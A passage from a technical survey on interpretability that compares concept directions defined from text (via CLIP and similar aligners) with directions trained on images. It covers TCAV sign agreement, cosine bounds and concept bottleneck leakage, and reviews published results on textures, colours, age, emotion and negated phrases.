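One could also train image-based directions in the same ResNet-50 on RIVAL10's human labels, which would provide the missing half of the comparison. This test would need a mismatched-concept baseline as well, because a direction that represents "bird" will rank photographs well for "beak" if birds are the only class with beaks. Using each attribute's score to predict the other attributes' labels would reveal this.

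Moayeri and colleagues also used the 28 text scores to build a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for a list of concepts and then predicts its class from those scores alone. Although the concept scores were far from perfect, the model classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels.

One likely reason is leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class that is unrelated to the concept. A yes-or-no label for "wings" carries one bit, but a continuous score can be slightly higher for planes than for birds, and the final layer can use that difference. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by predicting the class from only the concepts least related to it. If the model's scores for those concepts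 predict the class better than the true labels do, the scores contain extra information about the class.

Class accuracy is a poor way to compare text-defined and image-trained concepts. A post-hoc bottleneck adds a concept layer to a trained model, and that layer can use either image-trained CAVs or CLIP's text scores. Two bottlenecks, one of each kind, could have equal class accuracy and still assign different concepts to the same photographs.

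Debole and colleagues compared the concept scores with human labels instead. They tested three kinds of bottleneck that learn from vision-language models, on three datasets. Two rely on CLIP's similarity between image and text, and the third on labels from Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a description. All three used the human annotators' list of concepts, so a different vocabulary couldn't explain any disagreement. They measured concept accuracy by AUROC because plain accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 5% of images show a necktie, a model that never detects one is still right on 95% of them. They found that supervision from vision-language models can differ noticeably from expert labels, depending on the task, even when experts write the concept descriptions. The bottlenecks often predicted the right class from poor concept scores.

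Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, then tested how many human labels it takes to do better. They kept the vision-language model's image embeddings but learned to predict the concepts from a small set of expert-labelled images instead of from text. Their method, a Gaussian process, bases a new image's concept scores on those of labelled images near it in the embedding space. Across four datasets, it predicted concepts more accurately than the text-guided bottlenecks, even with labels for only 1% of the images. Bottlenecks that relied only on CLIP's annotations did worse than both this method and ordinary bottlenecks trained on human labels.

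If labels for a few images recover a concept from the same embeddings, the image encoder must already represent it, and the weakness is in the text score. Some of the labels' advantage may come from the Gaussian process, though, which can draw curved boundaries while a text embedding draws a flat one, so this isn't strictly a comparison of two directions. Labelling 1% of a dataset of 100,000 images would also give 1,000 labelled images, far more than the 20 in *LG-CAV*'s experiment. The two results are therefore compatible, since text can help when there are ten examples of a concept even if labels can work better when there are hundreds.

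### Recall@100 and its circular answer key

*LG-CAV* also tested directions made from words alone, on 40 ImageNet classes with a short description for each, such as "a fox animal with a long, bushy tail". For each description, CLIP picked the 50 test images that matched it best. Recall@100 is the share of those 50 that appear among the 100 images scoring highest along the LG-CAV. Average recall was between 73% and 86%, depending on the classifier. A random vector scored about 5%, as expected by chance when picking 100 images out of 2,000.

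The test is circular because CLIP supplied both the training scores and the answers counted as correct. If CLIP gives wolves high scores for the fox description, an LG-CAV that ranks the same wolves highly will score better than one that ranks only foxes highly. The result shows that the vector reproduces CLIP's ranking inside another model, but not that the ranking is right.

A classifier that reproduces CLIP well may not recognise concepts well. VGG-13, VGG-19 and ViT-B had the highest Recall@100 of the nine classifiers, at 84–86%, but were among the four with the lowest concept accuracy for the full hybrid on Broden. This is only a hint, because the two experiments used different concepts and different versions of the method. Replacing CLIP's 50 images with 50 labelled by people would remove the circularity and allow the same test to be used on an image-trained CAV.

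### Naming an image-trained direction

The comparison can also run in reverse, from a vector built without text to the words that fit it. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) takes the 100 images that score highest along a CAV and uses CLIP to compare them with 20,000 common English words. It ranks the words by how well each fits the whole set of images, then combines the top few into one shared description.

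To check the method, they built CAVs for the classes of two well-known datasets, where they already knew the correct names. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, nine of the ten names fitted. The top word for "airplane" was "aircraft", and for "dog" it was "puppy". The exception was "frog", whose top word was "mating", with "frog" itself in fifth place. For handwritten digits, the only failure was "one", whose top word was "makefile" and whose common description was "domains".

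A vector may be right even when its name is wrong, because CLIP may have mislabelled the images. The version of CLIP that Schmalwasser and colleagues used recognises 96.2% of CIFAR10 images but only 87.2% of the digits, and they stress that their method depends heavily on CLIP's quality. The two directions can also pick out different images when the name fits. The top five words for "ship" were "sailing", "yacht", "sail", "yachts" and "sailors", which suggests that the highest-scoring images were mostly sailing boats. A text-defined direction for "ship" might rank tankers and ferries as highly as sailing boats.

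Moayeri and colleagues mapped each of a classifier's class vectors into CLIP's space and had a language model, GPT-2, produce a one-word name for it. People who saw a collage of images from the class judged the word relevant for 92–95% of classes, depending on the model. This is a lenient test, since "animal" would be relevant to every animal class.

An analyst who already knows the concept can use a stricter score, the rank of the concept's own word among the 20,000. For the CIFAR10 vectors, the class name or its plural was in the top five for nine of the ten classes. The exception was "ship", but its top words all fit the class, so the analyst should accept synonyms and choose them before looking at the results.

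Naming becomes less reliable in early layers, where a vector may represent only a colour or a simple texture. CLIP processes the whole photograph, while a feature in an early layer depends on a small patch of it. One vector in an early block of a ResNet-50 was named "underwater" from whole images and "blue" from patches. Another was named "insects" from whole images and "verde", the Spanish and Italian word for green, from patches. Patches didn't always help. A vector that seemed to represent white got words such as "inbox". Still, an analyst who compared whole photographs might conclude that a text-defined direction for "blue" didn't match the first vector, so in early layers it makes sense to compare the patches that each direction picks out.

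## Comparing the TCAV scores that the two directions give

Two directions can select the same photographs of stripes but lead to different conclusions about whether stripes affect the zebra score, because a TCAV score depends on the gradient and not on how the features vary between images.

### Computing and comparing the scores

The analyst lists concept-class pairs, such as "striped" and zebra, including some with no obvious connection. For each pair, the analyst computes one TCAV score with the image-trained direction and one with the text-defined direction, using the same layer and class images.

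Each score then needs a significance test over repeated builds of its direction, either against 0.5, as Kim and colleagues do with a two-sided t-test, or against the scores of random vectors, as Nicolson and colleagues do. To rebuild a text-defined direction, which uses no random photographs, the analyst can reword the prompt, refit the aligner on other images or generate a new set of pictures. It makes sense to create the random vectors by sending unrelated words through the same aligner, so that they also contain any offset it adds to "striped". Both directions should get the same number of repeats, because with enough repeats even an average score of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5.

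The most basic comparison is whether the two scores have the same sign, meaning both are above 0.5 or both are below. With a significance test, each direction's result is positive, negative or unclear, and a disagreement is serious when one direction is significantly positive and the other significantly negative. Analysts also use TCAV to find which concepts matter most to a class, so the rank correlation between the two lists of concepts is worth computing for each class. The sign and rank comparisons can give different results, for instance when an aligner's offset flips many signs but leaves the ranking unchanged.

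*E-TCAV* defines a measure of agreement between layers that works equally well for two directions. Pick a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and check whether the two scores, $T_v$ and $T_w$, are on the same side of it. Both are above every threshold lower than the smaller score, and both are below every threshold higher than the larger one. The share of thresholds on which they agree is therefore

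$$\min(T_v, T_w) + 1 - \max(T_v, T_w) = 1 - |T_v - T_w|$$

The analyst averages this agreement over all pairs. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 have an agreement of 0.9 even though their signs are opposite (one is above 0.5 and the other below), while scores of 1.0 and 0.6 have the same sign but an agreement of only 0.6. The analyst therefore still needs to compare the signs.

This measure also gives high values for unrelated scores. If two unrelated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average agreement would be 0.67, and it would be higher still if most scores were near 1. The mismatched-concept baseline is the agreement between the text-defined score for one concept and the image-trained score for another, for the same class. *E-TCAV* compared layers of a ResNet-50 on "stripes" and several animal classes, using mean-difference directions. Agreement with the penultimate layer was 0.66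 for the second-to-last block and 0.24 for the fifth-to-last, so moving to another layer can lower agreement more than choosing directions at random.

### Why the penultimate layer gives only 0 or 1

Most of the published work on prompt-embedding directions uses the final features, where only a linear layer separates the features $z$ from the class scores. The score for class $k$ is then

$$h_k(z) = g_k \cdot z + b_k$$

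where $g_k$ is the class's weight vector and $b_k$ a constant. The gradient is $g_k$ for every image, which is why the TCAV score at this layer can only be 1 (if $g_k \cdot v$ is positive) or 0. *E-TCAV* states this as a theorem and uses it to save time, since one dot product replaces a pass through the network for every photograph.

The last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 or an Inception-v3 has the same property, because the network only averages the block's output over positions before the linear layer, and averaging is linear. This holds for the raw class score but not for the probability, whose gradient depends on the image.

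The average score over repeated builds can still fall between 0 and 1. *E-TCAV* trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair and tested "necktie" for the non-blond class, building 30 directions from photographs with and without neckties. In the last block of Inception-v3, the classifier directions had an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which are the values that 16 ones and 14 zeros would give. The mean-difference directions scored 1 every time. Both kinds came from photographs, so an analyst who compared a text-defined direction with the wrong kind could mistake a difference between estimators for an effect of using text.

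These averages partly measure noise. Suppose that the sensitivity varies between builds with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, in a bell shape. The average TCAV score at the penultimate layer is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take a concept with an average score of 0.70. Four times as many photographs would halve $\tau$ and raise the score to 0.85, and sixteen times as many would raise it to 0.98, although neither the model nor the concept has changed. A text-defined direction with little noise could score 1 where the image-trained direction averages 0.70, even if both have the same mean sensitivity. If $\mu$ is zero, the verdict stays a coin flip however many photographs there are, as *α-TCAV* points out.

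*α-TCAV* disputes Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to average the scores of many small runs, on the grounds that each small run gives a noisier direction. It uses all the images to train one CAV and replaces each yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score moves from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero then contributes about one half. Under the assumptions of *α-TCAV*, a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same average as the many-run method with equal or lower variance.

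The smooth score suits a comparison with text because text often supplies only one vector, but both directions must have length one and the analyst must use the same $\alpha$ for both. At the penultimate layer, the analyst can more simply report $g_k \cdot v$ and $g_k \cdot w$.

### How close the directions must be to guarantee the same sign

Scale the gradient to length one and call it $g$. Let $a = g \cdot v$ be its cosine with the image-trained direction and $\rho = v \cdot w$ the cosine between the two directions, both positive. The earlier split of $w$ into a part along $v$ and a remainder $u$ then gives

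$$g \cdot w = \rho a + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,(g \cdot u)$$

The part of $g$ at right angles to $v$ has length $\sqrt{1-a^2}$, so $g \cdot u$ can't be lower than $-\sqrt{1-a^2}$. Even in that worst case the sensitivity stays positive if

$$\rho a > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-a^2)}$$

Squaring both sides and cancelling $\rho^2 a^2$ leaves

$$a^2 + \rho^2 > 1$$

The angle from the gradient to $v$ and the angle from $v$ to $w$ must add up to less than 90 degrees.

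At $\rho = 0.54$, the average that Astolfi and colleagues found for two of their three generators, $a$ must exceed 0.84. *LG-CAV* measured $a$ in the last feature layer for concepts and classes with closely related names, and reported an average of 0.062 for image-trained CAVs on ResNet-18. At that value of $a$, $\rho$ must exceed 0.998. Two directions built from different photographs of stripes would normally have a lower $\rho$ than that, and a direction built from photographs and one built from words would be even less likely to reach it.

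Failing it only means that the sign isn't guaranteed. With $\rho = 0.54$ and $a = 0.062$, the text-defined cosine could be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.87. If the remainder pointed in a random direction, though, it would nearly always be close to perpendicular to the gradient, and values near those limits would almost never occur. In a layer with $m$ features, $g \cdot u$ would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the chance of the same sign would be

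$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, a \sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

This is about 82% for the 512 features of ResNet-18 and about 98% for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, where the average $a$ was 0.072.

Even if its assumption holds, the second figure is too high because it is calculated as if every pair had the average cosine. In *LG-CAV*'s TCAV results, 24% of the image-trained sensitivities were negative on ResNet-18 and 16% on ResNet-50, so many must lie close to zero. If the cosines follow a bell curve with those averages and shares of negatives, the expected rate of matching signs is still about 82% for ResNet-18 but falls to about 91% for ResNet-50.

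### Why the remainder isn't random

The remainder contains whatever the words and the photographs don't share, which could be the grassland behind the photographed zebras, the "colourful surfaces" requested in an image prompt, or an offset from the aligner. The target model represents grassland because it helps to recognise animals, so the zebra gradient may well have a sizeable component along the grassland direction. Unlike random noise, such influences push in the same direction every time, as the triangles did in the "red" vector of Nicolson and colleagues.

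With $\rho = 0.54$ and $a = 0.062$, the shared part contributes 0.033 to the text-defined cosine. A cosine of −0.04 between the gradient and the remainder cancels that contribution, and a more negative one flips the sign.

Trained features also vary along fewer dimensions than the layer has. If the gradient and the remainder were both random within the same 100 dimensions, the 98% for ResNet-50 would drop to 68%. The errors would also be correlated, because one offset shared by all the text-defined directions can reverse many concepts for the same class. A rate of 82% could then come from errors spread evenly over the classes, or from a few classes with nearly every concept reversed.

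An analyst who has both vectors can compute $g \cdot u$ directly. Comparing its size with $1/\sqrt{m}$ shows whether the remainder behaves like noise. If it doesn't, the photographs that score highest along $u$ may show what $u$ represents.

### LG-CAV's results on pairs that should be positive

*LG-CAV* reports two results for its Broden concepts. The first, "concept-to-class accuracy", is, despite its name, the average cosine between a CAV and the gradient of a related class. The second, which it calls the TCAV score, is based on whether that cosine is positive. This score is best read as the share of related concept-class pairs with a positive sensitivity. *LG-CAV* reports it only for the image-trained CAV and the full hybrid of text and photographs.

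| Method | Average cosine with related class, ResNet-18 | Average cosine with related class, ResNet-50 | Positive sensitivity, ResNet-18 | Positive sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-trained CAV | 0.062 | 0.072 | 76.2% | 83.8% |
| OA-TCAV (images only) | 0.101 | 0.109 | – | – |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.095 | 0.087 | – | – |
| Full LG-CAV hybrid | 0.246 | 0.261 | 96.2% | 98.2% |

Over all nine classifiers, the share of positive sensitivities averages 84% for the image-trained CAV and 97% for the hybrid. Text-to-Concept has a higher cosine than the image-trained CAV on every classifier, though the gap is small.

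The two percentages set bounds on how often the hybrid and the image-trained CAV agreed. On ResNet-18, their signs matched on between 72% and 80% of the pairs. If their signs were unrelated, they would match on 74%. The choice of method therefore reversed the conclusion for at least about a fifth of the pairs. The sample was probably small, because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/130. If it had 130 pairs, the 20-point gap between the two percentages on ResNet-18 comes from 26 of them.

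It is harder to say whether the hybrid was right in those cases. *LG-CAV* had a language model compare the names of concepts and classes, and kept the pairs with a similarity above 0.6 as the correct answers. Because this standard comes from text, it favours methods guided by text. It also assumes that a classifier uses every concept that sounds related to a class. But for dalmatians, Astolfi and colleagues found that the average TCAV score with real photographs was 0.94 for "spotted" and only 0.17 for "dotted", although a language model would probably give the two words a high similarity.

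Every pair in the test was supposed to be positive, so a method that gave a positive sensitivity for all concepts and all classes would have scored 100%. The test did not include pairs with unrelated names as a control, so a component shared by all the hybrid vectors could account for some of the improvement.

The choice of training images may also help the hybrid. For a concept such as "bus", many of the ImageNet photographs that CLIP selected would be from ImageNet's bus classes. A vector fitted to them would resemble the target model's weights for those classes and have a high cosine with the gradient for that reason alone. Removing those classes from the training pool and then scoring both methods on the same pairs would test this.

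### Small differences between small scores

For directions from generated images, Astolfi and colleagues mainly compare importance scores from Visual-TCAV. This method estimates how much each feature contributed to a class score, weights the features by the CAV, and adds up the contributions from the parts of the image where the concept appears.

The average difference between real and generated importance (0.039 to 0.043, depending on the generator) is large relative to the scores, because most of the real ones are 0.13 or lower. Across 30 of the 41 concepts, the average importance is 0.073 for real photographs, 0.045 for Flux, 0.042 for Stable Diffusion and 0.033 for GPT-Image-1. A typical difference is therefore more than half the size of a typical real score. For "leather" and the class "trench coat", the importance was 0.015 with real photographs and 0.001 with Stable Diffusion, so the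 generated direction lost over 90% of the effect even though the difference was only 0.014.

Astolfi and colleagues also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The three gaps were 20 to 32 percentage points, and all were highly significant. The test probably overstates their significance, because it treats the scores as independent although many images share the same CAV. It also compares whole distributions, so it would find no difference if the generated directions gave each concept's scores to a different concept. Comparing two sets of real photographs would show how large a gap is normal.

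They also publish ordinary TCAV scores, averaged over two layers in each of four networks. The table lists the three values for generated images in the order Flux, GPT-Image-1, Stable Diffusion.

| Concept and class | TCAV score, real | TCAV score, generated | Importance, real | Importance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.193 | 0.156, 0.110, 0.193 |
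| Feline, leopard | 0.97 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.125 | 0.049, 0.056, 0.038 |
| Leopard print, leopard | 0.98 | 0.50, 0.97, 0.67 | 0.128 | 0.063, 0.067, 0.088 |
| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92, 0.42, 0.39 | 0.171 | 0.032, 0.027, 0.018 |
| Woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.008, 0.003, 0.005 |

"Feline" and "woven" show why neither the TCAV score nor the importance score can replace the other. For "feline", the TCAV scores are almost identical, but the importance falls by more than half. For "woven", the importance scores differ by 0.005 at most, yet the TCAV score goes from clearly negative to mildly positive with Flux and GPT-Image-1. The importance is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction is enough to change the sign of the TCAV score.

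A higher cosine between the two directions doesn't reliably mean that their TCAV scores are closer. For "leopard print", the scores were closest with GPT-Image-1, which had the highest cosine (0.88), and furthest apart with Flux, which had the lowest (0.38). For "spotted", Flux again had the lowest cosine (0.26), but its scores were by far the closest.

In a tally of 27 of the 41 concepts, drawn from all four image sources, the real and generated TCAV scores differ by 0.12 to 0.13 on average, an agreement of about 0.88. The real scores of two different concepts from the tally differ by 0.28 on average, which gives a rough floor of 0.72 for agreement. The agreement between real and generated scores is a little over halfway from this floor to a perfect 1.

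The actual agreement may be even lower, because averaging over networks and layers hides disagreements that cancel out. For "asparagus" and the class "stone wall", the average score is 0.47 with both real photographs and Flux images. The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.46, so most of the individual scores must be near 0 or near 1, and the two directions could disagree in many cases without changing either average.

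### What happens when the concept disappears from the picture

Astolfi and colleagues also had GPT-Image-1 edit each concept out of the class images, for example the grass from photographs of golf balls. The concept's importance then fell by an average of 0.031 for directions from real photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 for directions from generated images. Astolfi and colleagues consider this smaller fall a weakness of the directions from generated images.

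However, the scores from generated images were lower to begin with. As a share of the average scores in the tally of 30 concepts, the drop is about 42% for real photographs and 36–40% for generated images. These percentages are rough because the drops cover all 41 concepts. They suggest that scores from both kinds of direction fall by a similar proportion after the removal, and that the smaller drop for generated images mostly reflects their lower starting scores.

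To check the editing, Astolfi and colleagues compared the fall in importance, measured with real directions, with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. The rank correlation was 0.66, so edits that lowered the importance more also tended to lower the probability more. The edits evidently removed something that the classifiers used, but they may have removed more than the concept. Removing "sphere" from a picture of a golf ball, for example, almost certainly removes the golf ball too, and both measures would then fall because the object is gone.

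## Which kinds of concept agree and which diverge

Whether a concept is a simple texture or an abstract idea is a poor guide to how well its directions agree. "Waffled" and "cast iron" both describe how a thing looks and feels, but their results differed widely when Astolfi and colleagues compared directions learned from real and generated photographs. The cosine between the two directions was 0.81 to 0.87 for "waffled", depending on the image generator, and 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". Comparing kinds of concept is also hard because researchers have used cosines for textures and objects, accuracy against human labels for colours and parts, and changes in a model's output for emotions.

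### Textures, materials and objects

The averages in this table are calculated from Astolfi and colleagues' cosines for 41 concepts and three generators. For the lowest and highest concepts, the cosines are averaged over the three generators, with positions also averaged.

| Source of the real photographs | Concepts | Mean cosine, positions averaged | Mean cosine, positions separate | Lowest | Highest |
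|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describable Textures Dataset (patterns) | 13 | 0.58 | 0.53 | frilly, 0.47 | waffled, 0.84 |
| Flickr Material Database (materials) | 10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | plastic, 0.40 | wood, 0.59 |
| ImageNet (objects, people, places) | 10 | 0.64 | 0.53 | lichen, 0.49 | steeple and guitarist, 0.78 |
| Search engines (mixed) | 8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | fin and cast iron, 0.25 | leopard print, 0.70 |

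Astolfi and colleagues label every concept as a texture or an object. The 25 textures average 0.55 and the 16 objects 0.56, so the label explains almost none of the variation between concepts. The source of the photographs explains about 26% of it, compared with 7 or 8% for a random split into four groups of the same sizes. Objects with ImageNet photographs average 0.64, while those with search-engine photographs average 0.42.

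Sampling noise can't explain that gap. ImageNet concepts had 50 photographs each and search-engine concepts had 100, so noise should have lowered the ImageNet cosines more. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet, so they may represent its pictures more easily. Astolfi and colleagues also picked the search-engine pictures by hand for diversity, which may matter because a generator that repeats one version of a fin will match a varied set badly.

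The choice of generator matters about as much as the source. The cosine for "striped" is 0.62 with GPT-Image-1, 0.58 with Flux and 0.34 with Stable Diffusion. For "cloister", Stable Diffusion is higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.39 for GPT-Image-1. The best and worst generators for a concept differ by 0.17 on average, nearly as much as the highest and lowest sources in the table.

The earlier study by Campi and colleagues shows much the same pattern with older generators. Averaged over the three generators they did not fine-tune, the cosine is 0.74 for 14 textures, 0.75 for the same ten ImageNet concepts and 0.57 for the other ten. Eight of the last ten are the concepts for which Astolfi and colleagues used search engines. "Guitarist" and "steeple" are not simple concepts but do as well as most of the textures, so these results don't support Campi and colleagues' view that simpler concepts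 such as textures do particularly well.

These averages have no baseline for comparison. Close-ups of bubbles, cracks and mesh all lack a background, which may raise the cosine between any two texture vectors. A texture at 0.58 could then show less agreement specific to the concept than a material at 0.52. Comparing kinds of concept fairly requires a separate mismatched-concept baseline for each kind.

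### Colours, shapes, digits and parts

The main evidence for simpler visual properties comes from testing how well text-defined directions recognise labelled images. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* aligned several ImageNet models with CLIP and tested how well they classified textures, colours, shapes and digits using directions defined only by text. The models did far better than chance on textures, colours and shapes, but most did barely better than chance on handwritten digits and house numbers. An adversarially trained ResNet did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which itself did poorly.

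Moayeri and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that telling a 3 from an 8 helps little in classifying ImageNet photographs, whereas stripes and round shapes help to identify animals and objects. If the target model doesn't represent the difference between digits, no wording can produce a useful direction for it. A direction trained on labelled digits might also fail, but they did not test that.

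Most of the models were more accurate than CLIP on colours, although they used CLIP's own text embeddings. The wording was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the image features. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their version of CLIP is less sensitive to colour. However, the test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so a single patch changes the accuracy by 9 percentage points.

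Moayeri and colleagues used real photographs and plotted the AUROC for each of the 28 attributes in RIVAL10. Parts of objects scored best, with nearly perfect AUROCs, and colours were the least reliable.

A photograph, unlike a plain swatch, has many colours. In one example, a picture of a truck contained a lot of blue sky, and the concept bottleneck model mistook the truck for a ship, largely because of its score for "blue". If the annotators labelled the colour of the truck, a direction that responds to blue anywhere in the picture will look inaccurate even if it represents blue well.

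Parts may score highly partly because they depend on the class, as beaks would if only birds had them. If wheels appear in every picture of two classes and in none of the other eight, a score based only on class can reach an AUROC of 1 for "wheels". For a colour found in 30% of the pictures in five classes and 10% in the other five, such a score would reach at most 0.66. RIVAL10 therefore favours parts over colours, and scoring each attribute within one class at a time would be a fairer test.

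Text-defined directions worked well for whole objects and scenes. Using only the category names, vision transformers trained without labels sorted ImageNet photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Scores for the scene "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet, which contains photographs taken in people's homes, than on ImageNet. These 2023 results are for models trained only on ImageNet, and they measure agreement with labels rather than with an image-trained direction.

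### Age, crowds, head pose and the look of a photograph

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for directions in CLIP's image features that sort pictures by a property that comes in degrees, such as a person's age. They tested image-trained and text-defined directions on the same images. They found the image-trained direction by linear regression on labelled photographs, and the text-defined one by searching 500 single phrases and 100 pairs of phrases, each pair describing the two extremes of the property. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the order each direction produces and the true order.

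| Property | Single phrase | Difference between two phrases | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Size of a crowd (UCF-QNRF) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Head tilted sideways | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Aesthetic quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
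| Decade of the photograph | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The image-trained direction did better on all of these. Part of its advantage came from training on about a thousand to tens of thousands of labelled photographs. But on Adience, a direction drawn between two photographs, one from each end of the age range, reached about 0.75, and the best text for age did little better.

These correlations also limit how much the two directions can disagree. If the text-defined ranking has a correlation of $a$ with the true order and the image-trained ranking has $b$, the correlation between the two rankings must lie in the range

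$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For age on Adience this gives 0.47 to 0.97, so the two directions must agree to a fair extent. For the decade of the photograph it gives −0.19 to 0.90, so the two directions could sort the pictures almost identically or in unrelated ways. Only comparing the rankings directly would show which.

Subtracting a second phrase greatly improved the directions for aesthetic quality but made the crowd directions worse, probably because "good photo" is vague without a description of a bad one, while "a huge crowd" is clear on its own. The crowd result is also the closest thing here to a test of counting, but a sense of density is enough to sort crowds of 49 to 12,865 people. It doesn't show whether the words "three dogs" and photographs of three dogs give the same direction.

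The low values for a head turned or tilted sideways have a different cause, because CLIP's image-trained directions fail for these properties too. Image-trained directions do better in other models, reaching 0.80 for left-right turn in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. An analyst who used CLIP's text to explain DINOv2 would therefore see a sharp disagreement for left-right turn. Rewording the prompt wouldn't help, since CLIP's image features hardly represent this property along any direction.

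Sonthalia and colleagues also used cosine to compare image-trained directions from different datasets. The two directions for age had a cosine of 0.36, the three for crowd size 0.26 to 0.54, and the two for aesthetic quality 0.29. Directions for unrelated properties averaged 0.07. If 0.36 is how well image-trained directions for age agree with each other, even a perfect text-defined direction could be expected to reach a cosine of at most 0.6 with one of them. For properties this broad, a low cosine between text-defined and image-trained directions may be due more to the photographs than to the text.

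### Emotion, size and position

Some newer models process words and images with the same weights, so both kinds of direction are in the same space from the start. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used three such models, which generate both text and pictures. For each of eight concepts, they wrote 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and made 100 pairs of pictures by editing one image towards each extreme. Each direction is the average difference within the pairs.

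They then added each direction to the model's features while it was generating, and had a language model judge whether the output showed more of the concept. "Recovery" is the effect of a direction from the other medium divided by the effect of the native one, so a value of 1 means both work equally well. The table gives results for the middle layers, with recovery measured on a model called UniAR.

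| Concept | Cosine, UniAR | Cosine, Emu3.5 | Recovery, text direction on pictures | Recovery, picture direction on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue or red) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion (happy or sad) | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (near or far) | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
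| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left or right | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | – |

Cosines expected by chance in UniAR have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even the cosine of 0.14 for chaos is well above chance. Noise in the examples explains very little of the disagreement, including the near-zero cosines for size, depth and position, because UniAR's directions from random halves of the pairs had cosines of at least 0.91 with each other. Scenery that happens to accompany a concept can't explain the disagreement either, because the edits kept the subject, pose, framing and background the same.

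Emotion, though an abstract concept, ranks second to colour and ahead of physical size. The kind of model seems to matter even more than the kind of concept. In the third model, Liquid, the seven concepts other than colour had cosines between −0.01 and 0.08 in the same layers. Zeng and colleagues suspect that directions transfer best in UniAR because its image encoder was trained to match language, while the other two models use encoders trained to reproduce pixels.

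For depth, the text and picture directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.03, yet each can produce nearly all of the other's effects. Their shared component is too small to explain this. Zeng and colleagues added the text direction to pictures at strengths of up to 15, which is a push of only 0.45 along the picture direction, while they applied the picture direction itself at strengths of up to 10. UniAR must therefore respond to more than one direction for depth. This means a text-defined and an image-trained CAV can have a cosine near zero and still lead an analyst to the same conclusion about the model.

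These results come from generative models, so they are indirect evidence about classifiers. They also cover only eight concepts, and the language model's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The evidence on style is even thinner and consists of examples. A direction built from formal and colloquial sentences gave UniAR's pictures more formal clothes and a luxurious minimalist look. One built from English and French sentences produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and also made people look more feminine. A text-defined style direction may therefore include many features that an analyst wouldn't look for in the photographs. None of these experiments covers concepts of function, such as "used for cutting".

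### Negated phrases and clinical signs

Text-defined and image-trained vectors can diverge for negated concepts. Swapping the concept images and the negatives exactly reverses a mean-difference vector, so if $v$ is the image-trained direction for "striped", the direction for "without stripes" is $-v$. Moayeri and colleagues observed that the word "without" often has little effect on CLIP's text embedding. If it has no effect, the text-defined direction is the same for both concepts, and a cosine of 0.55 for "striped" becomes −0.55 for "without stripes".

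The remedy is to write the positive phrase and reverse the vector. Moayeri and colleagues similarly searched for orange cats that were not indoors by scoring "indoors" as a separate concept and keeping the pictures with low scores.

For clinical signs, Nicolson and colleagues studied image-trained directions for melanoma and, separately, text-defined directions for chest X-rays. Their image-trained directions for melanoma signs were so unreliable that a disagreement with text-defined ones would be hard to attribute to the text.

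### What predicts agreement better than type

Ambiguous words explain some of the low cosines. "Glass" can mean a material or something to drink from, and its cosine averages 0.41. "Cast iron" is also a material, but Astolfi and colleagues classed it as an object, and their object prompt asks for a photo of the thing "in action and in its natural setting", which seems likely to produce pictures of pans and stoves. But "plastic" and "grass" have clear meanings, and their cosines average 0.40 and 0.41.

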